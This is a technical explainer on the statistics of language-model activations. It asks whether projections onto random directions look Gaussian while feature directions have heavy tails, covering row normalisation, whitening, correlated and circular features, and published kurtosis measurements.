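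Sun and colleagues argue that massive activations are largely a by-product of where transformers normalise their activations. In the 7-billion-parameter models they trained from scratch, an extra normalisation step at the output of each block reduced the largest value from 3,818 to 520. A variant that normalised attention inputs differently reduced it to 92. Neither change made the model worse at predicting text.

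*Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust* (2026) studies smaller models, with 160 and 290 million parameters, and reaches a different conclusion. The researchers gave each model a separate, protected channel for its answer, to test whether the outliers arose because the residual stream had too many jobs. The outliers reappeared inside the protected channel, and pressure to keep that channel sparse made them larger. The researchers take this as evidence that the outliers serve a function. The two results are compatible if models use outliers when the architecture makes them easy to produce, and perform the same function another way when it doesn't. Either way, we can't assume that a new model will be free of them.

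### What row normalisation and whitening repair

Row normalisation evens out lengths across inputs, while whitening evens out variance across directions. They therefore address different problems, as the excess kurtosis along the median random direction shows:

| Case | Original activations | After row normalisation | After whitening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running example (k = 100) | 0.09 | about 0 | 0.09 |
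| One active feature on average (k = 1) | 9.0 | 1.7 | 9.0 |
| One feature 100 times louder | 20 | about 0 | 0.09 |

When few features are active, whitening does nothing, because the variance was already about the same in every direction. Row normalisation removes the variation in length, except on inputs with no active feature, which are zero vectors and can't be normalised. At k = 1, these inputs account for the remaining 1.7.

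Either row normalisation or whitening makes ordinary features stand out from random directions again when a single loud feature has obscured them. Row normalisation shrinks the few very long vectors to the same length as the rest, and whitening shrinks the one direction in which they are long. The loud feature still has a heavy tail, with an excess kurtosis along d₁ of about 140 after row normalisation and 595 after whitening.

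This probably explains much of why row normalisation helps with real activations. On a million activations from GPT-2 Small, the ICA algorithm that Liu and Han used met its strict convergence test in 2 of 12 layers without row normalisation and in 8 with it.

But if one feature makes a token's vector very long, row normalisation divides by that length and makes every other feature on the token tiny. Sun and colleagues show that the normalisation step inside a transformer does the same thing. After it, tokens with massive activations have almost identical vectors, even if their other coordinates differed a good deal before. An analysis of row-normalised activations will therefore reveal little of what else those tokens represent.

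Row normalisation also makes constant offsets more prominent. When Simon and colleagues normalised each token's vector, the ratio of the mean to the spread rose by a median factor of 2.5 across GPT-2's layers and 5.3 across those of the vision model DINOv3-7B. The ratio rose because long vectors had been inflating the spread, and the size of the change suggests that vector lengths vary substantially between tokens in both models.

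Some activations also have a few dominant directions on ordinary tokens, and neither subtracting the mean nor equalising lengths will fix that. Simon and colleagues found that 4 of 4,096 principal components held 99% of the variance in Evo1, a genomic model. Subtracting the mean left 73% of autoencoder entries inactive at the start of training, while whitening reduced this to zero.

Whitening has drawbacks too, since it magnifies directions with very little variance, which may be mostly noise. In *Data Whitening Improves Sparse Autoencoder Learning* (2025), whitening raised accuracy from 0.754 to 0.809 on a test of how well a single autoencoder entry can classify text, but slightly reduced the share of variance explained. Whitening Qwen-2.5-7B's activations let Delisle and Tan cut error outside the dominant direction by 39%, but total error more than doubled. Removing the dominant direction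 before training and adding it back afterwards cut the same error by 38% without increasing the total. This suggests checking histograms by projecting out the leading principal component and seeing whether random directions still have heavy tails.

### Amplitudes with infinite variance

The features so far have all had finite variance, so adding enough active features of similar scale would make the mixture look Gaussian again. For some distributions, no number of features is enough. Suppose the probability that a feature's magnitude exceeds x falls as x^(−α) for large x, which is called a power law. If α is less than 2, the variance is infinite and the ordinary central limit theorem doesn't apply.

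Sums of such variables still approach a limiting shape if we rescale them by n^(1/α) instead of √n. The limit is a stable distribution whose tails have the same exponent α. These distributions are called stable because adding independent copies changes the width but not the shape. The Gaussian is the case α = 2, and the Cauchy distribution is the case α = 1. The average of a thousand independent Cauchy variables has the same distribution as one of them, because the largest term is comparable to the whole sum.

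If every feature had a symmetric stable distribution with the same α, histograms along a random direction and along a feature's own direction would have the same shape and differ only in width, so we couldn't use heavy tails to locate the features.

In the intermediate range, where α is between 2 and 4, the variance is finite, so the centre of the histogram does approach a Gaussian as more features are active. However, the fourth moment is infinite, and so is the excess kurtosis. The value computed from a sample is always finite, because the kurtosis of N observations can't exceed N, but it would tend to keep rising as we added more inputs.

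#### Do real features have power-law amplitudes?

The evidence is limited. Heap and colleagues drew feature values from a power law with α = 1 to illustrate how a random network transforms sparse inputs, but they chose this distribution for a toy model with three features and did not measure it in a language model. In the toy model of Chen, Chen and colleagues, the features' activation frequencies follow a power law, but their amplitudes lie between 0 and 1.

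Massive activations are weak evidence for power laws, even though they are extreme. A power law would spread the largest values out. At α = 2, the largest of many observations should be roughly ten times the hundredth largest. In Qwen2.5-7B, the largest and hundredth-largest values that Chen, Tian and colleagues report are 13,248 and 12,224. The outliers cluster around one size, as we'd expect if the same few tokens trigger the same mechanism each time. In Qwen3.5-9B, the values fall from 956 to 87.5, a factor of about 11. This fits a power law near the boundary at α = 2, but a hundred values are far too few to establish one, and they are single coordinates, not feature values.

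Strictly speaking, infinite variance is also impossible in a standard transformer. Each block normalises its input, so no coordinate entering the block can exceed √m in magnitude (apart from a fixed learned scale). Since the weights are finite, the block's output is bounded. The residual stream is the sum of the token's embedding and a finite number of these outputs, so it is bounded too.

Limiting feature amplitudes may not make the mixture look much more Gaussian if the limit is very high. Suppose amplitudes follow a power law with α = 1 up to a maximum of A times the smallest amplitude, and either sign is equally likely. With k active features, the excess kurtosis along a random direction is then about A/k. If 100 features are active and amplitudes range over a factor of 1,000, it would be about 10, which is about as heavy-tailed as one active feature with Gaussian amplitudes. Reducing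 it to 0.1 would require 10,000 active features.

Row normalisation limits the projections in this case too, because no projection of a unit vector can be larger than 1. When amplitudes vary this much, the largest active feature often supplies most of a vector's length, so the normalised vector points nearly along that feature's direction, much as in the one-feature model. Even if features had power-law amplitudes, then, normalising the activations could restore the difference between random directions and feature directions.

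## What happens when features are correlated?

The cumulant formula assumes that features are independent, but text routinely violates this assumption. A page about chemistry activates many chemistry features together, and some tokens may produce stronger activations across all features. This dependence adds cross terms to the formula that would vanish if the features were independent.

Suppose first that each active feature is equally likely to be positive or negative, independently of all the others. The features are then uncorrelated in the ordinary sense, but they may still depend on one another in when they are active and how large they are. The fourth cumulant of u·h becomes

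Σ cᵢ⁴κ₄(sᵢ) + 3 Σ cᵢ²cⱼ² cov(sᵢ², sⱼ²), with the second sum over all i ≠ j.

The second sum has a term for every ordered pair of features, or 400 million terms in the running example, so very weak dependence can add up. If the squared values of every pair had a correlation of 0.00005, the excess kurtosis along a random direction would double from 0.09 to 0.18. Detecting a correlation that small in any one pair would take several hundred million inputs.

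### Features that fire together

Suppose the features come in groups of g. All the features in a group are active on the same inputs, with probability p, but their amplitudes are independent Gaussians as before. The average number of active features is still k. We can treat each group as one term in the sum:

- When a group is active, its contribution to u·h is Gaussian with variance Q, the sum of cᵢ² over the group.
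- The contribution's fourth moment is 3pQ², which for small p is nearly the same as its fourth cumulant.
- Averaged over random directions, Q² is about g(g + 2)/m².
- There are n/g groups, so their fourth cumulants add up to about 3k(g + 2)/m².
- Dividing by the squared variance, (k/m)², gives an excess kurtosis of 3(g + 2)/k.

With g = 1 this is the familiar 9/k. The table keeps k = 100.

| Features per group (g) | Groups active on average | Excess kurtosis along a random direction |
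|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 0.09 |
| 2 | 50 | 0.12 |
| 10 | 10 | 0.36 |
| 50 | 2 | 1.6 |
| 100 | 1 | 3.1 |

For large groups, the result is close to 3 divided by the number of active groups, the same rule as for independent features that always have the same size. The random amplitudes within a large group average out, so every active group adds about the same squared length. The result therefore depends on the number of active groups, which can't be determined from a count of active features such as L0. If an autoencoder has 100 active entries per token, they might represent a hundred unrelated features or ten groups of ten.

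With groups of ten, a feature's own direction still stands out from a random direction, but less than before. Its excess kurtosis rises slightly, from 1.4 to 1.7, while that of a random direction quadruples, so the ratio between them falls from 16 to about 5.

### A shared scale

Now suppose that one factor multiplies every feature on an input, so that h = √V · h′. Here h′ follows the independent model, and V is a positive random number that differs between inputs. Let κ′ be the excess kurtosis of h′ along u, and let r be the variance of V divided by its squared mean. Multiplying out the moments gives

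excess kurtosis of u·h = 3r + (1 + r)κ′.

If half the inputs have a squared length of about 1 and half have about 3, V has mean 2 and variance 1, so r = 1/4. The excess kurtosis is then 0.75 + 1.25κ′. Adding more active features reduces κ′ towards zero but leaves the 0.75, which comes from the variation in length.

In the running example, this shared scale would raise the excess kurtosis from 0.09 to 0.86 along a random direction and from 1.4 to 2.5 along a feature's own direction, so the feature's value would be only about 3 times the random one. The squared values of any two features would have a correlation of only about 0.0003, so someone checking features in pairs would probably miss the shared scale.

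Row normalisation removes a shared scale completely. Whitening has no effect on a shared scale or on co-firing groups with independent amplitudes, because neither form of dependence makes the variance differ between directions.

### The precedent of natural images

Vision researchers ran into this problem in the 1990s. A linear filter computes a weighted sum of the pixel values in an image patch, so its output is a projection of the patch. Filters that respond to edges at a particular orientation have heavy-tailed outputs on photographs. ICA, which looks for heavy-tailed projections, finds filters of this kind, and they resemble the responses of neurons in the visual cortex. According to Lyu and Simoncelli's *Nonlinear Extraction of Independent Components of Natural Images Using Radial Gaussianization* (2009), many researchers took this as confirmation that the brain had evolved to represent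 images efficiently.

But filters with random weights also have heavy-tailed outputs on image patches, provided the weights sum to zero. If patches were mixtures of independent sources, these outputs should get closer to Gaussian as the patches get larger. The heavy tails probably come from differences in contrast between patches. A filter whose weights sum to zero ignores overall brightness, so its output is small on a patch of clear sky and can be large on a patch of leaves. Pooling the two kinds of patch gives a scale mixture of Gaussians for any such filter.

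Wainwright and Simoncelli studied this dependence in *Scale Mixtures of Gaussians and the Statistics of Natural Images* (1999), using wavelet coefficients, which are the outputs of filters at many positions and sizes. Neighbouring coefficients were nearly uncorrelated, but the standard deviation of one typically grew with the absolute values of its neighbours. They modelled the coefficients as Gaussians multiplied by a hidden scale, and showed that dividing the coefficients by an estimate of that scale makes them roughly Gaussian.

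The scale varies within an image. *Random cascades on wavelet trees* (Wainwright, Simoncelli and Willsky, 2000) models this by giving each position and filter size its own scales, which depend on those of the next coarser size. Large coefficients therefore cluster around an edge. This structure is somewhere between a single scale shared by everything and separate groups that fire together, and a language model could easily have a similar mixture.

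Lyu and Simoncelli tested the independent model on square patches from ten photographs, ranging from 3 by 3 to 15 by 15 pixels. They subtracted the local mean and applied ICA, then made two artificial data sets. For one, they resampled every ICA component independently, which kept each component's distribution but removed the dependence. For the other, they kept each patch's length as a vector and gave it a random direction. They measured kurtosis along a very large number of random projections of the original patches and both artificial sets.

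In the independent version, excess kurtosis ranged from about 2 to 13 for the smallest patches and concentrated near zero for larger ones, as the central limit theorem predicts. The real patches departed from this prediction, with average excess kurtosis consistently and substantially higher than in the independent version and close to that of the version with random directions.

The real patches had to match the random-direction version, because the average excess kurtosis of whitened data depends only on its lengths, which Lyu and Simoncelli had kept. The gap between the real patches and the independent version does show something about the patches, which is that they vary in length more than independent components would. The spread across directions was only a little wider for the real patches than for the random-direction version, so some filters did have heavier tails than others, but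 most of the heavy tail was common to all of them.

This made a filter's high kurtosis weaker evidence that the filter had captured structure, since a random filter would have had much of the same kurtosis. ICA also did little to make the outputs independent. For nearby pairs of outputs, it removed no more statistical dependence than decorrelation did, which was about 20%. A method that adjusts only the length of each whitened vector removed nearly all of the dependence.

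Lyu and Simoncelli's method rescales the vectors so that their lengths have the same distribution as those of Gaussian vectors. In 1,000 dimensions this is almost the same as row normalisation, because the length of a Gaussian vector varies by only about 2%. However, adjusting lengths could increase the dependence between widely separated pairs, which were already close to independent.

### Correlated values

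In the group and shared-scale examples, random signs kept the features uncorrelated, but features that take only positive values are correlated if they are active together. If we replace the amplitudes in the groups of ten with their absolute values, any two features in the same group have a correlation of about 0.64.

Correlations like this make the variance of the projection differ between directions, but they don't necessarily change the shape of any histogram, as with the Gaussian confined to three dimensions. Suppose ten of 1,000 dimensions hold half of the total variance. The variance along a random direction then typically differs from its average by about 22%. Even if each histogram is Gaussian, pooling projections from many directions would give an excess kurtosis of about 0.15, so it is better to measure each direction separately or whiten first.

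Whitening can only address dependence by making all projections of the data equally wide. Every projection of the whitened data is also a projection of the original data, apart from its scale, so whitening can't create or remove a heavy-tailed histogram. It only changes which direction produces that histogram and how likely a randomly drawn direction is to be close to it.

Correlated values also change which directions have the heaviest tails. When ten positive features are active together, they all push the activation vector towards the sum of their directions. In the running example with groups of ten, the excess kurtosis is about 15 along this shared direction, compared with 1.7 along any single feature's direction. Someone searching for heavy tails would therefore find the topic's direction before those of its individual features.

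### How a network might arrange correlated features

These calculations assumed that feature directions are random, but training may place related features close together. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* studies this in a setting where the features are known in advance. The researchers split Wikipedia text into blocks of 20 lines or paragraphs and recorded which of 10,000 common words each block contained, as a list of ones and zeros. They then trained an autoencoder to compress each list into a much shorter vector and rebuild the list from it. Each word is a feature with its own direction, and the words are correlated as they are in real text.

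In the usual picture of superposition, interference is noise, and the network reduces it by keeping directions apart and setting small or negative readings to zero. If features are correlated, interference can instead carry information about the feature being read. The simplest case is a linear autoencoder whose data vary in no more than m directions, where m is the length of the compressed vector. The argument takes three steps:

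- The reading of word i is ‖wᵢ‖²fᵢ plus interference, where fᵢ is the word's value (measured from its mean) and wᵢ is its vector, which need not have length one.
- The best linear autoencoder rebuilds such data exactly, so the whole reading equals fᵢ.
- The interference must therefore equal (1 − ‖wᵢ‖²)fᵢ, which is proportional to the signal.

This arrangement also needs smaller weights. The squared lengths of the word vectors add up to m, whereas in a network that stores every word at full strength, the total is about one per word. Weight decay, a common training penalty on large weights, therefore favours the arrangement with smaller weights. With 200 dimensions, the trained autoencoder grouped words by meaning, with clusters for sports and for names. The clusters weakened with 800 dimensions and came back when the researchers added weight decay.

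For example, when "Christmas" was the only word in the input, the autoencoder reconstructed it with a value of 0.2 instead of 1. Related words such as "December" raised that value, and the surrounding words improved the result in 81% of the test blocks that contained "Christmas". When the related words appeared without "Christmas", a negative offset and setting negative values to zero helped prevent a false positive.

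A model with 800 dimensions handled interference in both ways. A linear readout could explain at least half the variance of each of the 522 most frequent words. Another 4,073 words needed a nonlinear readout to reach that threshold.

The projection onto a word's own direction doesn't include the step that prevents false readings, so its heavy tail would contain blocks about December that never mention Christmas. The interference is no longer nearly Gaussian noise unrelated to the signal, as it is for independent features with random directions. We can estimate the effect by giving the directions within each group of ten positive features an overlap of 0.5 with one another:

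| Direction of projection | Excess kurtosis, random directions within a group | Excess kurtosis, overlap of 0.5 within a group |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.36 | about 0.4 |
| One feature's own | 1.7 | 11 |
| The group's shared direction | 15 | 25 |

Overlap makes a feature's own direction much easier to tell from a random one. But the tail along that direction reflects the whole group, and the direction all ten features share has an even heavier tail. A feature can also have a meaningful position and still be inaccurate. The word autoencoder reconstructed some words poorly, explaining less than 30% of their variance, but even these words clustered by meaning.

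The word autoencoder is much simpler than a language model, and its features are words in a long block of text rather than what a model computes for a single token. The researchers also trained a small two-layer transformer to recall which words had appeared so far, and found similar clusters in it. Neither experiment measured the kurtosis of projections, so the figures in the table are only illustrations.

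### Features with more than one dimension

Some dependence may come from treating one feature as several. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud et al., 2025) calls a feature irreducible if no rotation or shift can split it into independent parts, or into parts that are never active together. A point on a circle cannot be split into two features because its horizontal position restricts its vertical one, whereas latitude and longitude could count as separate features if they were independent.

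To search for such features, the researchers grouped the directions of sparse autoencoders by similarity and examined the activations that each group reconstructed. In GPT-2, the days of the week, the months and the years of the twentieth century each lay on a circle, in order. Mistral 7B, a larger model, had circles for days and months. The researchers then gave Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B problems such as which day is two days after Monday. In the early layers, they moved the activation to another day's position on the circle and set everything outside the circle's plane to its average. This changed the answer nearly as much as replacing the layer's entire activation at that token, which is good evidence that the models use the circle.

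If a circular feature is active with probability p, and its position when active is a uniformly random point on a circle of radius 1, then its second moment along any direction in the circle's plane is p/2 and its fourth is 3p/8. Its excess kurtosis is 3/(2p) − 3 at every angle, or 297 when p = 0.005. The result is the same for days of the week, if the seven days are equally common and evenly spaced around the circle. We can therefore use heavy tails to find the plane, but we can't use kurtosis to pick out an axis within it. Any pair of axes that ICA returns there would be arbitrary.

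For random directions, a circle counts as one active feature, not two. With K circles active on average, the excess kurtosis is about 3/K, the same as for K independent features of constant size. The two coordinates of a circle are strongly dependent, but when one is large the other is small, which keeps the length steady. Mixtures of multidimensional features therefore still look Gaussian as long as enough features are active and they are independent of one another. Engels and colleagues likewise assume independence between irreducible features rather than between single directions.

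Engels and colleagues found few such features that they could interpret, and say they don't know whether the models contain few or the method misses them. The circles in GPT-2 vary in radius, so they are closer to cones, and the distribution along a cone's axis could have a heavy tail.

A circle may consist of several correlated features. In the word autoencoder, each month was a separate feature, but the twelve months formed a circle because January occurs with February and December more often than with August. Correlations can't explain every such pattern, though. The same researchers trained a network to identify which of two American cities lies further north, south, east or west. No pair of cities was specially associated in the training data, yet a linear readout could recover the cities' coordinates from the network's internal vectors. Accuracy fell from 98% to 93% when the researchers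 kept only the coordinate directions, and to 22% when they removed those directions. Twelve correlated features in one plane and one circular feature can produce the same projections, so a histogram can't show which is present.

### What limit theorems require

The central limit theorem doesn't need full independence. According to Bobkov and colleagues, Sudakov showed that projections onto most directions have nearly the same histogram if no direction has a variance far above the average. For that histogram to be Gaussian, the vectors must also have nearly equal lengths. A scale factor that is shared by all coordinates but varies between vectors prevents this, however many coordinates there are.

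Their error bound is larger when the variances are unequal. For vectors in m dimensions, the average error is at most a constant times (M + σ) log m/√m, where M is the largest variance in any direction divided by the average variance, and σ measures how much the squared length varies. In the example where ten of 1,000 dimensions hold half the variance, spread equally among them, M is 50, and whitening reduces it to 1.

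Bobkov, Chistyakov and Götze (2019), in *Normal Approximation for Weighted Sums Under a Second Order Correlation Condition*, obtained a faster rate by also limiting the dependence between products of coordinates. Let X₁, …, Xₙ be uncorrelated, with mean 0 and variance 1. Their condition is that, for every choice of numbers aᵢⱼ,

Var(Σ aᵢⱼXᵢXⱼ) ≤ Λ Σ aᵢⱼ².

If X and −X have the same distribution, the average error over random coefficients is at most a constant times Λ log n/n. Without that symmetry, the bound needs another term for third-order dependence.

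For features with random signs, Λ is at most twice the largest fourth moment plus the largest eigenvalue of the matrix of covariances between squares. These are the covariances in the cross terms at the start of this section. We can apply the bound to both kinds of dependence after dividing each feature by its standard deviation:

- **Groups of g.** The largest fourth moment is 3/p and the largest eigenvalue is about (g + 2)/p, so Λ is at most about (g + 8)/p. The error bound is then proportional to (g + 8) log n/k. Like the excess kurtosis, it grows with the size of the groups and shrinks with the number of active features.
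- **A shared scale.** Every pair of squares has covariance r, so the largest eigenvalue is at least about rn. Λ grows in proportion to n, and the bound never shrinks. No theorem could do better here, because the limit really isn't Gaussian.

The condition is sufficient but not necessary. We can also apply it directly to whitened activation vectors, with m coordinates in place of n features. Λ must then exceed the excess kurtosis along every direction, including the feature directions, by at least 2. In the earlier example with one feature 100 times louder than the rest, the loud feature had an excess kurtosis of 595 after whitening, so Λ is at least 597. With m = 1,000, Λ log m/m is more than 4. The error cannot exceed 1, so the bound is useless unless its unspecified constant is small, even though a typical random direction in that example has an excess kurtosis of only 0.09.

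## What do measurements on language models show?

When a model processes a batch of text, its activations at one layer form a table with a row for each token and a column for each coordinate. Researchers have measured kurtosis from such tables in three ways, and "Gaussian" means something different in each.

The argument about sparse features concerns kurtosis over inputs. We fix a direction, project every row onto it, and get one number per token. Other studies compute kurtosis over coordinates, treating the m entries of a single row as the sample and averaging the result over tokens. Others pool every entry in the table into one histogram. The three can disagree completely, as these hypothetical cases with 1,000 dimensions show:

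| Activations | Excess kurtosis over inputs, random direction | Excess kurtosis over coordinates of one token | Excess kurtosis, all entries pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running example (k = 100) | 0.09 | about 0 | 0.09 |
| Running example with rarer features (k = 1) | 9.0 | about 0 | 9.0 |
| 1,000 features along the coordinate axes, exactly 100 active, each +1 or −1 | about 0 | 7 | 7 |
| No sparse features: Gaussian coordinates, one of them shifted by 30 standard deviations on every token | 0 | about 220 | about 220 |

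With k = 1, an activation vector usually contains at most two features. Their directions are random, so the entries of the vector look like a Gaussian sample even though projections over inputs have heavy tails. In the last case, every projection over inputs is exactly Gaussian, and the heavy tails in the other two columns come from a constant.

### Over inputs, along a fixed direction

The measurement closest to the argument is the one Liu and Han made in 2026. They ran GPT-2 Small, Gemma 2 2B and Qwen 3.5 2B Base on documents from the Pile, a large public collection of text, cutting each document off at 1,024 tokens. For every layer, they recorded the residual stream at one million randomly chosen token positions and divided each vector by its length. They then computed excess kurtosis over the million tokens along three kinds of direction:

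- 32,768 random unit vectors per layer
- the decoder directions of publicly released sparse autoencoders, which are the directions an autoencoder adds together to rebuild an activation
- the directions that ICA found in the same activations

In all three models, random directions stayed close to Gaussian. The autoencoder directions had higher excess kurtosis, and the ICA directions had the highest.

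Liu and Han plot the medians for each layer and list the excess kurtosis of 50 randomly chosen ICA components from each model. The median of those 50 values is about 24 for GPT-2 Small, 17 for Gemma and 22 for Qwen. Of the 150 components (a few of which come from the embedding layer), 19 have an excess kurtosis above 100, and the highest is 298.

ICA searches for non-Gaussian directions, so it could find some even in noise. Suppose we have N samples of whitened Gaussian noise in m dimensions and choose the direction that points at one sample. That sample's projection is about √m, and its fourth power adds m²/N to the average, so the direction has an excess kurtosis of about m²/N. For a million tokens, this is 0.6 in GPT-2 Small's 768 dimensions and about 4 in the roughly 2,000 dimensions of Gemma and Qwen. Most of the ICA components have far higher excess kurtosis, but nine from Gemma and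 Qwen have values between 0.2 and 1.2, which are too small to be evidence of non-Gaussian structure.

This problem doesn't affect the autoencoder directions, because autoencoder training doesn't use kurtosis. The heavy tails along these directions are therefore better evidence that feature directions stand out than the ICA results are. However, autoencoder directions may lean towards the parts of the space where activations vary most, which a uniformly random direction mostly misses. Random directions that lean the same way would be a better-matched baseline and would show how much of the difference comes from this.

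The difference between the ICA and autoencoder directions is harder to interpret. ICA gives directions for reading features, which can be chosen to reduce interference from other features, while the autoencoder's decoder gives directions for writing them. So we would expect projections onto the ICA directions to have heavier tails even if both methods had found the same features.

#### What row normalisation hides

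The near-Gaussian result for random directions is less informative, because row normalisation makes it likely whatever the features are. Raw activations could give a very different result. The earlier estimate for Llama-3.1-8B put the excess kurtosis along a typical random direction above 100, assuming one token in 128 had a massive activation. If only the first token of each 1,024-token document had one, the same calculation would give about 400. Making the outliers eight times rarer reduces their contribution to the variance but gives the distribution heavier tails.

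A layer without superposition, meaning one with no more features than dimensions, could also have near-Gaussian random directions and heavy-tailed ICA directions. The 50 components from GPT-2 Small have a mean excess kurtosis of about 44. If a layer consisted of 768 independent components, one per dimension, with that mean and equal variances, then by the rule for random mixtures a random direction would have an excess kurtosis of about 3 × 44/768, or 0.17.

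### Over the coordinates of one token

In a 2023 study, Elhage and colleagues measured the kurtosis of residual stream vectors over their 1,280 coordinates in a model with 200 million parameters. They used the convention in which a Gaussian has a kurtosis of 3. The average over tokens was far above 3 in the model's own coordinates, but almost exactly 3 after they applied one fixed random rotation to all the vectors.

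A random rotation would give roughly the second number for any vector, so that number is not evidence that random directions mix many features. The rotation turns a fixed vector h into ‖h‖w, where w is a uniformly random unit vector. The average fourth power of a coordinate of w is 3/(m(m + 2)), as before, so the kurtosis of the rotated entries averages 3m/(m + 2), which is 2.995 for m = 1,280.

The vector h could contain thousands of active features or only one. Even if h were zero in every coordinate except one, the rotation would reduce its kurtosis from about 1,280 to about 3. The kurtosis of a single rotated vector typically differs from 3 by about 0.14, and averaging over tokens whose vectors point in different directions brings it closer.

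The measurement therefore tests whether some coordinate axes are special, and gives no information about how many features are active. Elhage and colleagues designed it to test for a set of such axes, which they call a privileged basis. They point out that a kurtosis above 3 implies a privileged basis, but a kurtosis of 3 doesn't rule one out.

In one of their experiments, the researchers trained a model with a fixed random rotation between the residual stream and the layers that read from it and write to it. The model learned just as well as the original. The activations had a kurtosis of almost exactly 3 in the residual stream's coordinates, but after the rotation, in the coordinates that the layers use, their tails were about as heavy as in the original model. A rotation can't add or remove features, so the difference comes entirely from the choice of axes.

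Coordinates matter more inside the multilayer perceptron (MLP) of each transformer block, where every coordinate is a neuron with its own nonlinear response. This creates a pressure, absent in the residual stream, to align features with individual neurons during training. *Sliding Networks* (2026), a paper on alternative designs for the residual stream, measured both places in one trained model, using 16 token vectors from eight texts. In the first block, the inputs to the neurons had an excess kurtosis of 29 to 79 over coordinates, while the residual stream after that block had about −0.12. Neuron inputs were not heavy-tailed in every block, and their median excess kurtosis across all 12 blocks was only about 0.5.

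### All coordinates and tokens together

The best-known claim that activations are Gaussian comes from pooled data. *Basic Facts about Language Model Internals*, a 2023 post by the AI safety company Conjecture, showed histograms of all the residual-stream values in GPT-2 Medium for a sequence of text. In both an early and a later block, the histogram looked like a bell curve with a few extreme outliers. Conjecture attributed the bell shape to the central limit theorem.

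It also raised the question of how the network keeps specific information if it mixes everything into a Gaussian. In the feature model, the two are compatible because each feature remains readable along its own direction.

Several readers doubted that the curves were Gaussian. One commented that exponential decay fit the histograms well and a Gaussian did not. Another suggested a mixture of many Gaussians with similar means. A third had found in unpublished work that activation tails fell roughly as e^(−x), much more slowly than the e^(−x²) of a Gaussian. This reader recommended the logistic distribution, a bell curve with exponential tails, and guessed that random directions would be closer to Gaussian because of the central limit theorem.

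Curve fits from 2024 supported doubts that activations are Gaussian. Each fit pooled one layer's activations on sentences with a given subject and style. For three Pythia models, the logistic distribution or a close relative fit best in 85% of cases. For three GPT-2 models, Student's t-distribution with few degrees of freedom, which has even heavier tails than the logistic, fit best in 37% of cases.

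These results show that the histograms were described incorrectly, but they aren't evidence against the argument about random directions. Pooling coordinates can produce heavy tails even when each one is exactly Gaussian over inputs. If the coordinates have different variances, the pooled histogram is a scale mixture of Gaussians, as is the t-distribution. Pooled Gaussian coordinates would have the logistic distribution's excess kurtosis of 1.2 if the standard deviation of their variances were about 63% of the mean variance. Differences in their means also affect the histogram's shape. Conjecture found that the outlying coordinates in GPT-2 Small stayed large across tokens and blocks, much like the shifted coordinate in the table above.

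A bell-shaped histogram pooled over coordinates doesn't support the argument either. Adam tends to make some coordinate axes unusual, so they aren't a random sample of directions.

*Expected Attention* (2025) uses the approximately Gaussian shape of activations to predict which earlier tokens a model will attend to, and discards the rest from memory. It found that hidden states were roughly Gaussian, with a few heavy-tailed outliers. It also cites earlier work in which hidden states looked Gaussian before the attention and MLP layers and closer to a Laplace distribution inside them. The Gaussian approximation can be good enough for this purpose even if it is inaccurate in the tails, where features are easiest to detect.

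### Transformers with and without residual connections

In *The Quantization Benefits of Residual-Free Transformers*, Ji, Sabanayagam and colleagues (2026) changed how a network mixes its activations and measured the effect. They were interested in quantization, which stores numbers with fewer bits and works poorly when a few values are far larger than the rest.

Each layer in a standard transformer adds its output to the existing activation vector, while in a residual-free transformer the output replaces the vector. The researchers trained one model of each kind, both with 24 layers and 768 coordinates, using the same data, initialisation, optimiser and learning rate. They plot one histogram of activation values per layer, so their kurtosis figures appear to pool coordinates and tokens.

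| Model | Mean excess kurtosis, step 12,000 | Mean excess kurtosis, step 50,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Residual-free | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| Residual, otherwise identical | 39.5 | 115 |
| Residual, with default initialisation and AdamW (a variant of Adam) | 3,204 | 23,142 |

The matched pair gives strong evidence that residual connections allow heavy tails to develop, although it is only one pair of small models. The optimiser also matters a great deal. With the default initialisation, replacing AdamW with KL Shampoo, the optimiser used for the matched pair, reduced the final value from 23,142 to 186.

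If one of 768 coordinates had the same large value on every token, the pooled kurtosis could not exceed about 768. In layer 8 of the AdamW model it reached 73,998, so the extreme values must also be concentrated on a small share of tokens, as massive activations are. A kurtosis of 115 could come from either extreme values on a few tokens or a constant offset.

#### When does mixing lower kurtosis?

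Ji and colleagues explain the difference with two results about independent coordinates. The first, derived earlier, is that mixing d coordinates with random weights divides their excess kurtosis by about d/3.

In a residual-free layer, each output coordinate is a mixture of neurons, so neurons take the place of features here. The researchers calculate that the output of a GELU neuron with Gaussian input has an excess kurtosis of about 3.1. Mixing 3,072 such neurons, the number in each of their MLPs, with random weights would reduce this to about 0.003. That is of the same order as the measured 0.01, but trained neurons can be much sparser than the calculation assumes.

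The second result concerns a residual layer, which keeps the old coordinate x and adds a random mixture to it. Suppose x has variance 1 and excess kurtosis γ, and the mixture has variance r. When there are many coordinates, the exact expression that Ji and colleagues derive simplifies to

new excess kurtosis ≈ γ/(1 + r)².

The same rule applies to a feature in nearly Gaussian interference, where excess kurtosis is multiplied by the square of the signal's share of the variance. Here the old coordinate is the signal. With r = 1/2, for example, one layer reduces the coordinate's excess kurtosis to 44% of its previous value, whereas full mixing would divide it by hundreds.

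The formula explains why heavy tails last longer with residual connections, but not why they grow. Under its assumptions, every layer brings the coordinates closer to a Gaussian. In the trained residual model, average excess kurtosis nearly tripled between steps 12,000 and 50,000, so the trained layers must have been adding heavy-tailed values. The assumption of random weights is probably the one that fails, because training can make a layer write a very large value to one coordinate.

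Pooled kurtosis can also vary greatly with depth in other residual models. In a released model similar to Qwen3, with about 600 million parameters, Ji and colleagues found an excess kurtosis of 192 at layer 3 and 2.3 at layer 26. They measured after the normalisation step before attention, which gives all vectors about the same length apart from a learned scale. The heavy tails at layer 3 must therefore come mostly from a few large coordinates rather than a few long vectors.

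The residual-free model learned despite its near-Gaussian coordinates. It averaged 43.5% on eight multiple-choice benchmarks, compared with 45.2% for the best residual model of the same size. The two models presumably represent many of the same features, but the researchers did not look for them in the residual-free model, and their measurements don't show whether its feature directions have heavy tails.

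### What would test the argument directly?

None of these studies reports the kurtosis over inputs of raw activations along random directions. This measurement would be simple to add to ICA Lens. Liu and Han suggest future work on the geometry that row normalisation exposes.

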